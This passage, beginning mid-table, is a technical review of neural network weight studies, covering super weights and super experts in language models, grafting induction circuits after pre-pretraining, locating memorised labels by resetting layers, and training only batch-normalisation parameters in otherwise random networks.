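| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3 → 60.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9 → 34.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3 → 25.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8 → 25.1 |

OLMo-1B's perplexity rises by a factor of 3,663 and OLMo-7B's by about 4,400, yet OLMo-7B still answers most of the questions correctly. Subramanian and colleagues point out that the test only checks which of four fixed answers the model rates most likely, and it can still rank them correctly even if it can no longer write. They also zeroed only two of the four coordinates that Yu and colleagues list for OLMo-7B, so its accuracy might have fallen further if they had zeroed all four.

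In five other models, they instead zeroed two of the largest down-projection weights, with no measurable effect. They conclude that the phenomenon does not apply to all language models. But one of the five was Llama-3.2-1B, in which Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found four super weights by searching for activation spikes. Zeroing those four turned the model's answer to a simple equation into repeated fragments. Su and colleagues give sample outputs and no scores, but the change is clear. In this model, then, choosing weights by size missed the super weights. It is not known whether the other four models have any.

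### Critical experts

Su and colleagues mainly studied mixture-of-experts models, where a router picks a few expert MLPs for each token. They call an expert a super expert if it helps create massive activations and the largest output of its down-projection is both above the 99.5th percentile and more than a tenth of the model's maximum. Qwen3-30B-A3B has three among its 6,144 experts. Removing them raised its perplexity from 8.70 to 59.86 and cut its score on the MATH-500 problems from 88.0% to 1.4%, while removing three random experts from the same layers had almost no effect. A large output isn't enough to make an expert critical, since removing three last-layer experts with extreme outputs left perplexity at 8.71.

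In DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, removing ten super experts raised perplexity only from 3.33 to 5.18, but the MATH-500 score fell from 97.6% to 4.0%. In OLMo-7B, by contrast, perplexity rose enormously while the test score fell fairly little. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts each token when the preceding text is correct. A model solving a problem has to continue from its own output, so small errors can build up until it repeats itself. The comparison with random experts is also less fair here than in Qwen3, because five of the ten super experts are shared experts, which process every token, and a random choice would rarely include any.

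Su and colleagues showed that zeroing a single weight in each of Qwen3's three super experts is enough to cause the failure. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, found that removing candidate super weights from the same three experts breaks the model. In three other mixture-of-experts models, removing Wesel's candidates did no harm. Some of the spikes used to find these candidates appeared with only one prompt. Others remained after the candidate weight was removed, so something else must have caused them.

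The two studies disagree about what the weights in Qwen3 do. Su and colleagues think they help the model recognise where a text should end, because without them the model repeats itself until it reaches the length limit. Wesel found that zeroing them made the end-of-message marker more likely, and at ordinary settings the damaged model often stopped immediately.

The evidence that super experts support attention sinks is better. Attention sinks are tokens, usually the first in the text, that attract much of the attention although they carry little content. In a standard attention head the weights on all tokens must add up to 1, so the head can put most of its weight on a sink when no other token is useful. When Su and colleagues removed Qwen3's super experts, attention to the sink fell by about 90%. Yu and colleagues had found that sinks remained after they removed a super weight, perhaps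 because part of the massive activation also remained. In the example above, RMSNorm reduces a spike of 1,000 to about 64, and a spike of 250 still comes out at about 62.

If super experts matter because they create attention sinks, removing them should do less harm to a model that has another way to attend to no token. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) tested two models on labelling online comments. Removing the super experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B lowered its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.466 to 0.328, the score for giving no labels. In gpt-oss-20b, every attention head has a learned option to attend to no token, and removing the super experts left the score roughly unchanged (0.631 before, 0.660 after). The two models differ in many other ways, so this isn't a clean test of the sink explanation. But *Attention Sink in Transformers*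 (2026) also reports that changing the attention function can eliminate sinks and massive activations without reducing what the model can represent. A trained model may therefore depend on a super weight for a function that a different design could perform without one.

How often the router uses an expert doesn't reliably show how important that expert is. Aleksandrov and colleagues removed the least-used half of the experts in every layer from two versions of Qwen3 adapted with learned prompts. This removed all three super experts, and the models no longer produced readable answers. When the researchers removed the same number of experts but kept those three, the models had F1 scores of 0.803 and 0.768, close to the 0.816 and 0.805 of the intact models.

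Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, likewise found that no routing or activation statistic they tested in three models reliably predicted which experts mattered. In early and middle layers of one model, OLMoE, removing seven of the eight active experts raised the average loss by less than 0.083. But they removed experts at one sampled token at a time, and this test could easily miss experts that act mainly on the first token.

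### Training only the selected weights

Subramanian and colleagues also tested whether such important weights are good ones to fine-tune. They trained selected weights on 2,251 ARC-Easy questions for three epochs, with all others frozen. They compared this with training weights at random positions in the down-projections and with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that adds the product of two thin trained matrices to a frozen matrix, so every entry can change.

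| What they trained | Trained parameters in OLMo-1B | OLMo-1B accuracy (%) | OLMo-7B accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60.65 | 73.3 |
| Selected weights | 100 | 25.30 | 26.3 |
| Selected weights | 4,096 | 26.30 | 26.1 |
| Selected weights and their neighbours | about 36,864 | 25.59 | 26.1 |
| Random positions in the down-projections | 4,096 | 64.18 | not tested |
| LoRA on the down-projections | 1.31 million | 68.77 | not tested |
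| LoRA on the attention matrices | 2.1 million | 66.88 | 77.3 |

However, the trained weights are not the ones whose removal broke the models. In each OLMo model, the pruning test removed two weights chosen from activation spikes. According to the study's methods and results, the weights trained were the 100 to 8,192 largest. Its limitations section instead describes them as Yu and colleagues' spike coordinates, but there are only two of those for OLMo-1B and four for OLMo-7B. Even Subramanian and colleagues' own scan of 1,000 texts found only 58 spike positions in OLMo-1B. Nearly all the trained weights must therefore have been large weights outside the spike positions, and zeroing large weights did nothing in the five models where Subramanian and colleagues tried it.

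The result shows only that training many of the largest weights alone, with these settings, ruins performance in the OLMo models, which is a narrower conclusion than the paper's. It doesn't show what would happen if only the super weights were trainable, or that large weights can't learn. Accuracy fell from about 60.65% to chance, so the updates destroyed an ability the model already had rather than merely failing to teach it anything. A lower learning rate might have prevented this.

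The random-position result comes from a single run on OLMo-1B. Its gain of 3.5 points over the untrained baseline may reflect variation between runs, since LoRA on the attention matrices scored 66.88% in one run but averaged 62.90% over ten others. The gap of almost 38 points between random and selected positions is far too large for such variation to explain. But the random positions were all in down-projections, while about half of the 100 largest weights are in other matrices, so the two sets differed in location as well as size.

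Subramanian and colleagues attribute the collapse partly to large, uncoordinated changes, since direct training moved the selected weights by 8.19% on average. In OLMo-1B these weights average 0.206 in magnitude, so the typical shift was about 0.017. Neighbouring weights are about 58 times smaller, so the same shift would change one of them by several times its own size. The optimiser, AdamW, takes steps of roughly similar size for large and small weights, so the random weights probably changed by a greater percentage without harming the model.

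They also suggest that large incoming activations amplify each update, making the loss curve more sharply at super weights. If an activation is M times the typical size, the curvature should be M² times as great. They measured the curvature in another model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, where M was mostly between 5 and 10. The results support the explanation only weakly, because the median curvature at their candidate positions was 0.86 times that at random positions, although a few candidates had far higher values.

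The LoRA results separate importance from trainability more clearly. Applying LoRA to the attention matrices improved OLMo-1B's average accuracy by about two points over ten runs, while leaving every down-projection weight unchanged, including the super weights. The model could therefore improve at the task without any change to the weights whose removal harms it most.

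## Resetting or keeping one part, then retraining

Most of the experiments described so far damage a small part of a trained network. The opposite test keeps a small part and resets everything else, and without further training the resulting network almost always performs at chance. For example, a trained attention head reads information about each token from particular directions in the residual stream. If the embeddings (the vectors that first represent the tokens) are reset to random values, that information arrives in other directions, and a random output layer then turns the head's output into arbitrary words. The head may therefore contain a useful mechanism that this test cannot detect.

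Researchers therefore retrain the network after the reset and measure how much of a head start the kept part gives. If P is the perplexity after a fixed amount of retraining, a graft recovers this share of the donor's gain:

(P_random − P_graft) / (P_random − P_donor)

P_random is the performance of a network that started with entirely random weights, and P_donor is the performance of one that started with all the donor's weights. A share of 100% means that the graft is as good a starting point as the whole donor, though this may not hold for a different amount of retraining. The kept weights may still be unable to do the task alone.

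Fine-tuned networks are different because a reset can return weights to pretrained values that already work together. In *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* (2026), keeping only the fine-tuned MLP weights in the image model CLIP preserved 98.9% of the accuracy gained on a chart task, but resetting only those weights to their pretrained values lowered accuracy by just 1.4 percentage points.

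### A circuit for completing repeated text

Fittschen and colleagues used grafting to find out why a short first stage of training, called pre-pretraining, speeds up later training on English. They trained donor models, twelve-layer transformers with 127 million parameters, on up to 100 million words of English, German or Turkish, on sequences of part-of-speech tags, or on Shuffle-Dyck, an artificial language of brackets in which every opening bracket must eventually be closed. They then replaced the tokenizer, randomly reinitialised the embeddings and output layer, and trained each model on English it had not seen. The baseline skipped the first stage.

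After 10 million words of the second stage, the best English donor had a perplexity 45% below the baseline's. The reduction was 37% for Turkish, 35% for German, 20% for part-of-speech tags and 11% for Shuffle-Dyck. Most of the benefit can't be knowledge of English, since donors trained only on Turkish or German produced nearly as large a reduction.

The researchers suspected an induction circuit, a group of attention heads that continues repeated patterns. Given the text "a b c a b", it predicts "c" in four steps:

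1. In the first layer, called layer 0, some heads copy each token's identity into the residual stream, and the MLP adds a nearly constant vector at every position.
2. A previous-token head in a later layer attends from each position to the one before it. At "c", it adds the information that the preceding token was "b".
3. At the second "b", an induction head compares the current token with this information at earlier positions. The match is at "c".
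4. The induction head copies the identity of "c" to the output.

The constant vector matters because a previous-token head has to attend by position, whatever the tokens are. These models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. If the query and key are otherwise the same everywhere, the match between two tokens depends only on the distance Δ between them:

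score(Δ) = Σ_p A_p · cos(θ_p · Δ − φ_p)

Here θ_p is the rotation of pair p per position, A_p its strength and φ_p a learned offset. If φ_p = θ_p, every term is largest at Δ = 1, so the head attends to the preceding token. The donor mainly uses its fastest-rotating pairs for this. One of its previous-token heads put 99% of its attention on the preceding token, but only 8% after the researchers zeroed those pairs. Zeroing the output of the layer-0 MLP reduced this share to 3%, but replacing that output with its average left the head fully working.

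The timing also fits. In a 100-million-word training run, the English donor's advantage peaked at about 30% while only the model that started from the donor had induction heads. The advantage mostly disappeared between 15 and 30 million words, as the baseline formed its own induction heads.

### Grafting and re-drawing the circuit

Fittschen and colleagues tested whether the circuit causes the head start by copying parts of the English donor into a randomly initialised network. Separately, they randomly reinitialised the same parts in the donor. They trained every model on 30 million words before measuring it.

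| Components | Share of the gain when only these come from the donor (%) | Share left when only these are re-drawn (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 14 | 30 |
| 2 previous-token heads | 31 | 87 |
| 4 induction heads | 19 | 71 |
| All 6 of these heads | 15 | 59 |
| 6 random heads | −12 | 97 |
| Layer 0 and 2 previous-token heads | 64 | 28 |
| Layer 0 and 4 induction heads | 39 | 14 |
| Layer 0 and all 6 heads | 79 | 6 |
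| Layer 0 and 6 random heads | 37 | 28 |

Grafting layer 0 alone recovers 14% of the gain and grafting the six heads alone recovers 15%, but grafting both recovers 79%, far more than the sum of 29%. Layer 0's contribution therefore depends on what has already been grafted. It adds 14 points if it goes in first and 64 if the heads are already there. Re-drawing layer 0 removes 70 points and re-drawing the six heads removes 41, which adds up to more than the whole gain, but re-drawing both removes only 94. The heads can't work without the signals from layer 0, so the two parts behave like p and q in the product p·q·x. Adding their separate shares leaves out the interaction between them when grafting and counts it twice when re-drawing.

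The two tests also rank the heads differently. Grafting the previous-token heads helps more than grafting the induction heads, with or without layer 0, but re-drawing the induction heads does more damage. Retraining may replace previous-token heads more easily, since some runs from the same donor developed extra ones. Adding a correct part can even reduce recovery, as when adding the induction heads to the previous-token heads without layer 0 lowers it from 31% to 15%.

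The random heads come from the same layers as the circuit's heads. Adding them to layer 0 gains 23 points, compared with 65 for the circuit's heads, so some of the benefit comes from having more trained heads. The graft is also larger than the word "circuit" suggests, with about 9.7 million parameters (7.7% of the model), including all twelve heads and the MLP of layer 0. The control changes only the heads, so it doesn't show whether another complete layer could replace layer 0.

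### A hand-built circuit and a fading advantage

Copied weights might still contain hidden knowledge of language, so Fittschen and colleagues built the circuit by hand. They measured statistics of the donor's circuit on random tokens, then added the required structure to a random network's weights without copying any of the donor's weights. They put the new heads in the same positions as the donor's and set φ_p = θ_p in the fast pairs of the previous-token heads. The induction heads worked before any training.

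After 30 million words, the median perplexity was 70.5 for the hand-built circuit, 70.9 for the full donor and 88.4 for the baseline. The hand-built circuit recovered 102% of the donor's gain over the baseline, and its difference from the donor is within the variation between runs. Different weights that perform the same function as the donor's can therefore give as good a head start.

Surprisingly, the hand-built circuit did better than the copied one, which recovered 79%. The copied heads had trained alongside the donor's other layers, which are replaced by random ones in the grafted network, while the researchers designed the hand-built heads to work in a random network. This may explain the difference, but they didn't test it.

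The advantage fades with more training. After 300 million words, perplexity was 32.9 with the English donor and 33.2 for the baseline, a difference within the noise. It was slightly lower, at 32.2, with the Shuffle-Dyck donor, which had no induction circuit to transfer. The induction circuit was enough for most of the advantage at 30 million words, but a network trained for longer learns its own and no longer benefits from receiving one. Compared with a random start, English donors trained on only 1 million words raised perplexity by about a quarter after another 10 or 30 million words of training.

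The share also depends on the baseline. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) reproduced a 5.4% improvement in perplexity from pre-pretraining on cellular automata (patterns generated by simple rules). Changing only the scale of the random embeddings improved the baseline by 9.0%, more than pre-pretraining had. If the share's denominator is this sensitive to the choice of random weights, a figure such as 79% applies only to the comparison that produced it.

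### Copying all the attention or all the MLP weights

Other researchers have copied one type of weight from every layer of a donor network, set the rest randomly, and then trained the whole network. They disagree about whether attention or MLP weights are more useful to copy, but they used different tasks and changed different things between donor and recipient.

Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, trained two-layer transformers on artificial tasks, such as repeating a sequence. They then copied all or some of the weights from these donor models into new models and trained those on other tasks. On a task that required finding the value paired with a given key in a list, models that started with all the donor's weights reached 18.8% accuracy, while models that started with only its attention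 weights reached 99.0%. The donor's MLPs must have made this task harder to learn. On another task, adding numbers written with their digits reversed, copying the MLPs or the whole donor worked better than copying only the attention weights.

Their follow-up, *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026), combines two donors in one experiment. One had learned to remove repeated items from a sequence, and the other to predict the next state of a cellular automaton. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs, in per cent.

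| Starting weights | Finding a value | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All random | 11.3 | 59.1 | 76.4 | 82.7 |
| Attention from the first donor | 88.9 | 81.1 | 54.4 | 98.1 |
| MLPs from the second donor | 8.7 | 63.1 | 70.5 | 77.1 |
| Both | 94.4 | 80.3 | 82.9 | 99.4 |

On reversed addition, the second donor's MLPs were no better than random weights when copied alone, but they raised accuracy by more than 28 points when the network already had the first donor's attention weights. The induction circuit showed the same kind of interaction. The combined network's accuracy on this task had a standard deviation of about 17 points across runs, so its lead over the random start is uncertain, though its lead over the attention-only graft is much clearer.

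In larger models, the best part to copy depended on the text. Copying only attention worked best for computer code without comments, copying only MLPs for ordinary language, and copying the whole donor for code with comments and mathematical text. To match a model trained from scratch on web text, a model with copied MLPs needed 42% as much text, and one copied from the whole donor needed 55%. In the small models, shuffling the weights within each layer sharply reduced the benefit of copying, so the size of the weights alone doesn't explain that benefit.

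Coser, Zollo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification*, copied some of the weights of pretrained networks into new ones and found that the attention weights mattered most. The pretrained networks had learned only to fill in hidden parts of the training data. After copying the weights, the researchers trained the new networks on the labels of the same data. The two tasks were to classify CIFAR-10 images presented as a long sequence of pixels and, in PathFinder, to decide whether a path joins two points in an image.

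| Weights copied from the donor | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | PathFinder accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 67.2 |
| Attention | 53.2 | 68.6 |
| Attention and normalisation | 51.5 | 67.7 |
| Attention and embeddings | 57.8 | 70.9 |
| Attention, normalisation and embeddings | 71.4 | 78.1 |
| MLPs, normalisation and embeddings | 49.5 | 66.9 |
| All | 72.1 | 85.0 |

Adding the learned normalisation parameters to a graft of attention alone made no useful difference, but adding them when the graft also included the embeddings raised accuracy by 13.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.2 on PathFinder. Coser and colleagues explain that query and key weights produce the learned attention pattern only if their inputs have the right scale and distribution, which the embeddings and normalisation layers help determine.

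Coser and colleagues describe attention as the main carrier of the benefit, but copying only the attention weights brings little. It gives 53.2% on CIFAR-10, no better than the 53.5% they reached by freezing all attention weights at random values and training the rest on the labels. Attention is needed for most of the gain in these deeper models, but it is far from enough on its own.

A one-layer model has no earlier layers to disturb the attention pattern. In this model, copying only the query and key weights gave 60.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, about the same as copying all the weights (60.3%). Copying everything except the query and key weights gave 50.2%, and training from scratch gave 48.6%. The learned queries and keys mostly matched each position with its neighbours, a pattern the model had trouble learning from labels.

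*Copy the Same, Distill the Difference* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that the MLPs were the useful part to copy from image transformers with ordinary attention into ones with linear attention. Linear attention combines queries and keys differently and needs less computation. In one comparison on ImageNet, accuracy was 76.5% from a random start, 75.6% with copied attention weights, 80.2% with copied MLPs and 80.8% with all the weights copied. Each MLP still did the same calculation in the new network, but the old queries and keys no longer produced the same attention.

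Qin and colleagues then trained recipients to imitate the output of the donor's attention blocks as well as to classify images. Accuracy rose from 76.5% to 79.4% for randomly initialised recipients, and from 80.2% to 81.4% for those with copied MLPs. The donor's attention was therefore useful to the new network even though its weights were not, so a failed weight transfer doesn't show that the donor learned nothing useful in that part.

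### Locating memorised labels

Retraining can also show that a layer is not the only place where information is stored. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) changed 10% of the labels in image datasets to random wrong ones. A network can reproduce these labels only by memorising them. Earlier work had suggested that memorisation takes place in the last few layers.

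They first rewound one layer at a time to earlier checkpoints, without retraining. Accuracy on the wrong labels had stayed below 20% until epoch 30, but rewinding a late layer to an epoch before that often did little harm. Largely the same layers mattered for the wrong labels as for the correct ones.

They then reset one layer to its starting values, froze the other layers and retrained the reset layer only on correctly labelled images. For most layers of a small ResNet, including the last few, the network again gave the mislabelled images their memorised wrong labels with nearly 100% accuracy. The reset layer was not retrained on those images, so the information must have survived in the other layers, and the reset layer only had to learn to pass it on.

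Maini and colleagues warn that the test supports a conclusion only if the wrong labels come back. If they don't, the layer may have stored them, or retraining may have found a solution that doesn't use what the other layers stored. The second happened with one layer of the network trained on MNIST, where accuracy on the wrong labels rose above 70% during retraining, then fell below 10% by the end. The information was still available in the other layers, but a researcher who looked only at the final accuracy would have missed it.

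In a search for individual channels, zeroing about five on average was enough to change the prediction for a mislabelled image, compared with about sixteen for a correctly labelled one. The important channels were spread over many layers. Their location also depends on how the network is trained. Maini and colleagues trained another network in which certain channels were active only for particular images. Switching those channels off cut accuracy on the mislabelled CIFAR-10 images from 99.3% to 3.1%, and on the correctly labelled training images from 99.9% to 90.8%.

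### Memory and graph search

Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity*, trained a 25-million-parameter transformer on two abilities. Removing any one type of weight destroyed both, which showed only that every type was needed. They therefore compared how well each ability recovered with retraining after a reset.

One ability was memorising sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Without memorisation, specifying each token after the first takes log₂ 2048 = 11 bits, or 63 × 11 = 693 bits per sequence. If the model gives each of those tokens a probability of one half, each needs only 1 bit, so the model has memorised 630 bits of the sequence. The other ability was breadth-first search. The model received a new graph with 32 nodes and had to list the edges that the search visits, in the right order. Because the graph was new, the model couldn't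 have memorised the answer and needed a procedure to find it.

To study graph search, Peng and colleagues reset one type of weight in all layers and retrained the whole model on the search task. The ability returned fastest after they reset the MLPs, followed by the value and output weights, then the query and key weights, and most slowly after they reset all the attention weights. The model recovered faster from the MLP reset than from the query and key reset even though the MLPs have 15.7 million parameters and the query and key weights only 4.2 million. When the researchers trained one type of weight at a time on a related search task, MLPs learned more slowly than attention weights, so the fast recovery isn't simply because MLPs learn such tasks faster. These results suggest that much of the search procedure is in the attention weights.

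All the versions eventually returned to nearly perfect accuracy, so this conclusion depends on how quickly they recovered, and early speed can be misleading. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) removed layers from small language models and used short retraining runs to predict their recovery. For two models, the predicted limits for mathematics were 0.10 and 0.04, where 1 is full recovery, but longer retraining reached 0.29 and 0.34. A third was predicted to recover fully but reached 0.58. Peng and colleagues avoided this problem by following recovery all the way on their search task, but in a short test on a harder ability, slow recovery could look like permanent loss.

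Memorised random sequences allow a stricter test, because a model can't work out a sequence it has lost. Peng and colleagues took a model trained only to memorise, reset one type of weight, retrained the whole model on 10% of the sequences, and tested it on the other 90%. The table shows the highest percentage of the original memory that returned for each of three amounts of memorised material. The capacities are estimates based on 3.6 bits per parameter.

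| Amount memorised | Query and key weights reset (%) | Value and output weights reset (%) | MLPs reset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of the capacity of the query and key weights | 42.45 | 35.39 | 0.00 |
| 75% of the capacity of the MLPs | 2.91 | 4.89 | 0.02 |
| 150% of the capacity of the whole model | about 1.8 | about 1.8 | 0.26 |

With the smallest amount, over a third of the memory came back after either attention reset, even though the model never saw those sequences again. The sequences must have survived in the remaining weights, and retraining restored access to them. None of the memory came back after the MLP reset. Peng and colleagues conclude that the MLPs store most of the sequences and the attention weights help retrieve them.

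The positive results are stronger evidence than the zeros because, as Maini and colleagues warned, a memory that doesn't return may still be there. This probably happened after the attention resets in the other rows, where recovery was low even though the MLPs kept all their trained values. Peng and colleagues attribute these low figures to the difficulty of restoring access to a larger memory. The zero in the first row could also be partly due to failed access, since resetting the MLPs destroys almost four times as many parameters as resetting the query and key weights. Because recovery after an MLP reset rises to 0.26%, Peng and colleagues suggest that attention weights start to store sequences when the MLPs are full. The trend fits their suggestion, but the amount of memory is very small.

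Another experiment, which did not reset any weights, supports the distinction between storage and access. Peng and colleagues started from the model with both abilities, trained one type of weight on a new search task and froze the rest. They measured how much of the old memory remained, with and without 1% of the old sequences mixed into the new training data.

| Weights trained on the new task | Memory kept without old sequences (%) | Memory kept with 1% of old sequences (%) |
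|---|---|---|
| Query and key | 54 | 80.14 |
| Value and output | 19 | 75.52 |
| MLPs | 28 | 56.34 |

Training the value and output weights damaged the memory most, but including a few old sequences in the training data prevented most of the damage. The same sequences protected less of the memory when the MLPs were being trained. This is expected if the value and output weights mainly provide access to information that the MLPs store.

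Peng and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small pretrained language model, one type of weight at a time. When the task was to predict the output of computer programs, training only the query and key weights gave 29.4% accuracy, and the model still correctly answered 67.2% of the factual questions it had answered correctly before. Training only the value and output weights gave almost the same accuracy, 29.2%, but the model still correctly answered only 33.0% of those questions. Training only the MLP weights gave 21.1% accuracy, and the model still correctly answered 6.8% of the questions.

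For learning new facts, the order was reversed. Training only the MLPs gave 92.2% recall, close to the 93.7% from training all the attention and MLP weights. Training only the value and output weights gave 30.0%, and training only the query and key weights gave 1.0%. These experiments changed trained weights without resetting any, so they show which weights can learn a task and how much old knowledge is lost, but not where the pretrained model kept its facts. Training the MLPs in Qwen also lost more old facts than training the value and output weights, the opposite of the small model's result without old sequences. Peng and colleagues suggest that realistic tasks also use some factual knowledge, which may preserve access to it, as the 1% of old sequences did.

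## Training a small part of a network whose other weights are random

When researchers train only one type of weight in a pretrained model, the frozen weights already compute useful features. If the frozen weights are random instead, any improvement must come from training the few other parameters. In 2020, Frankle and colleagues froze a network's other weights at their random initial values and trained only γ and β, the scale and shift parameters of BatchNorm.

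### Training only γ and β

Frankle, Schwab and Morcos froze a ResNet's convolutions and output layer at their random starting values and trained only γ and β, the scale and shift parameters of batch normalisation. Training could therefore only stretch, shrink, flip or shift each normalised feature. ResNet-110 still reached 69.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Random guessing gets 10%, and the same network reaches 93.3% when all its parameters are trained. The table gives the accuracy of several networks trained with only γ and β.

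| Network | Dataset | Number of γ and β | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-14 | CIFAR-10 | 1,120 | 48 |
| ResNet-14, 32 times as wide | CIFAR-10 | 35,800 | 73 |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 8,290 | 69.5 |
| ResNet-434 | CIFAR-10 | 32,500 | 80 |
| ResNet-866 | CIFAR-10 | 64,700 | 82 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 53,100 | 17 (top-5) |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 105,000 | 25 (top-5) |
| ResNet-200 | ImageNet | 176,000 | 32 (top-5) |

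Top-5 accuracy is the share of images for which the right class is among the network's five best guesses. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so random guessing scores 0.5%.

Accuracy rises with both depth and width, since either adds random features for γ and β to scale and shift. On CIFAR-10, doubling the number of γ and β parameters by adding layers raises accuracy by about 5.9 points, compared with about 5.0 by widening them. A deeper network can also combine its features in more steps, which may explain the difference.

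On ImageNet, a frozen random output layer might limit accuracy because it can't learn fine distinctions between so many classes. When Frankle and colleagues trained the output layer along with γ and β, top-5 accuracy rose by about 25 points, to at most 57%, and top-1 accuracy reached 32%. This involves training many more parameters, since the output layer of ResNet-200 has about two million. But training that layer alone gave a top-5 accuracy of only 2.7%, so it could make little use of the random features without trained γ and β. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, training the output layer made little difference.

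### Whether any small set of weights would do

ResNet-866 has about 65,000 γ and β parameters, more than a third as many as all the parameters in ResNet-14. To test whether any 65,000 parameters would do as well, Frankle and colleagues trained two randomly chosen weights in each convolutional channel instead of its γ and β. Accuracy was 17 to 21 points lower on CIFAR-10 and never exceeded 4% (top-5) on ImageNet. They also report a CIFAR-10 accuracy of 56% without naming the network. That figure would fit the widest network, which reached 73% with γ and β, a gap of 17 points. It would not fit ResNet-866, where the gap would be 26 points.

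Matching the accuracy reached by training only BatchNorm's γ and β required training eight randomly chosen weights per channel in the shallower networks and sixteen in the deeper ones. This is probably because of where the parameters sit in the network. In the last stage of a CIFAR-10 ResNet, most channels add up the effects of 576 weights, so changing two of them barely alters the feature, while changing γ rescales the whole feature.

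Ordinary weights can do better than a similar number of γ and β parameters if they make up a whole small network instead of being scattered through a large random one. Frankle and colleagues searched for small ResNets with about as many parameters in total as the large ones have γ and β, and trained them fully. At best, these small networks were 5 to 10 percentage points more accurate than the large ones with only γ and β trained.

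Other parts of a ResNet besides γ and β can also learn alone. Some skip connections contain a small convolution that changes the shape of the signal. In ResNet-14, training only these convolutions and the output layer gave 49% accuracy, slightly better than training γ and β, but used about three times as many trainable parameters. In ResNet-101, it gave 35% top-5 accuracy, clearly better than training γ and β, but used over forty times as many.

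### Selecting among random features

Suppose a frozen layer adds three random features, f₁ + f₂ + f₃, and the task needs f₁ − f₃. Setting γ to (1, 0, −1) solves it without changing the features. Trained γ values suggest that the networks do much the same thing on a large scale. When only γ and β were trained, 27% of γ values ended up within 0.01 of zero in ResNet-110, 33% in ResNet-101, and between 44% and 48% in VGG networks. In ordinary training of ResNet-110, 4% did.

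To test whether small γ values still mattered, Frankle and colleagues set all those within 0.01 of zero to exactly zero. Accuracy didn't change. In the ResNets, this switched off between 24% and 38% of the features. The only thing they had used to encourage small values was the usual weight decay, which they also applied to γ.

Training also made a quarter of the γ values in ResNet-110 negative, compared with about 5% in ordinary training. A negative γ reverses a feature, so the ReLU responds when the feature is below its average instead of above it, and β shifts this threshold. Together, γ and β left 28% to 39% of the ReLU outputs at zero more than 99% of the time.

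Biases can select features too. *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (Williams, Ryoo and colleagues, 2024) proves that a network with one sufficiently wide hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region when only its hidden biases are trained. The proof starts from a small network that approximates the function. A wide enough random layer will almost certainly contain units close to each unit of that small network, and strongly negative biases can switch off all the others. The proof requires enormous widths, and Williams and colleagues use it only to show that such biases exist.

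Their experiments needed far less. They used one set of random weights with 32,000 hidden units for seven tasks, each sorting small greyscale images into ten classes, and trained a separate set of biases for each task. Accuracy was similar to that of a fully trained network of the same size on most tasks and significantly worse on only one, although the fully trained network had about 25 million trainable parameters. Other researchers have kept the weights random and used training to choose which individual weights to remove.

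### Why γ does not hold an ordinary network's performance

Networks can reach nearly full performance when trained without γ and β. When Frankle and colleagues trained ResNets without these parameters but with all others trainable, accuracy fell by only 0.5 to 2 points on CIFAR-10 and about 2 points on ImageNet. In VGG networks it didn't fall at all. The 69.5% result therefore doesn't show that γ and β hold most of what a normally trained ResNet-110 has learned. These results also don't show what would happen if someone removed γ from a finished network that had trained with it.

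The networks that score 69.5% and 93.3% have the same design but learned different things. In the first, only γ can change, so it selects among random features. In the second, training also changed about 1.7 million other weights, and γ rescales the features those weights learned. The second network's γ values also vary less than half as much as the first's, and few of them switch a feature off.

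The effect of the starting values of γ and β depends on whether the other parameters are trained too. Starting both at 1 lets more of each feature through the ReLU. When only γ and β were trained, this raised accuracy from 82% to 84% in ResNet-866 and from 32% to 37% in ResNet-200. When all parameters were trained, it lowered accuracy by 3.5 points in the widest CIFAR-10 network and caused many runs of the deepest networks to fail.

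Testing whether γ and β alone hold an ordinary network's performance would require keeping their trained values and resetting every other parameter. Frankle and colleagues didn't run this test, but accuracy would probably be near chance, as it is in other networks when only a small trained part is kept. Each γ value suits the feature it multiplies, and after the reset its channel would compute an unrelated feature.

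### What normalisation parameters can express

Giannou, Rajput and Papailiopoulos (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Tuning Only the Normalization Layers*, prove that, with the right choice of γ and β, a large enough random ReLU network can compute exactly the same function as any given fully connected network.

Take one layer of the target network, with d inputs, d outputs and a weight matrix W*. Giannou and colleagues replace it with two random layers. W₁ maps the d inputs to d² hidden units, and W₂ maps those back to d outputs. They choose the normalisation parameters in three steps:

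1. Make the hidden layer's β so large that the input to every ReLU is positive. Each ReLU then passes its input on unchanged. This is possible because the proof only considers inputs of length 1 or less.
2. Use the next layer's β to subtract the constant that this adds.
3. The output is now W₂ΓW₁x, where Γ is a matrix with the hidden layer's γ values on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Choose γ so that W₂ΓW₁ = W*.

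For each entry of W*, the last step gives one equation:

W*_ij = Σ_k (W₂)_ik · γ_k · (W₁)_kj

There are d² equations and d² unknown γ values. The hard part of the proof is showing that these equations have exactly one solution with probability 1, because their coefficients are products of the same random weights and so aren't independent.

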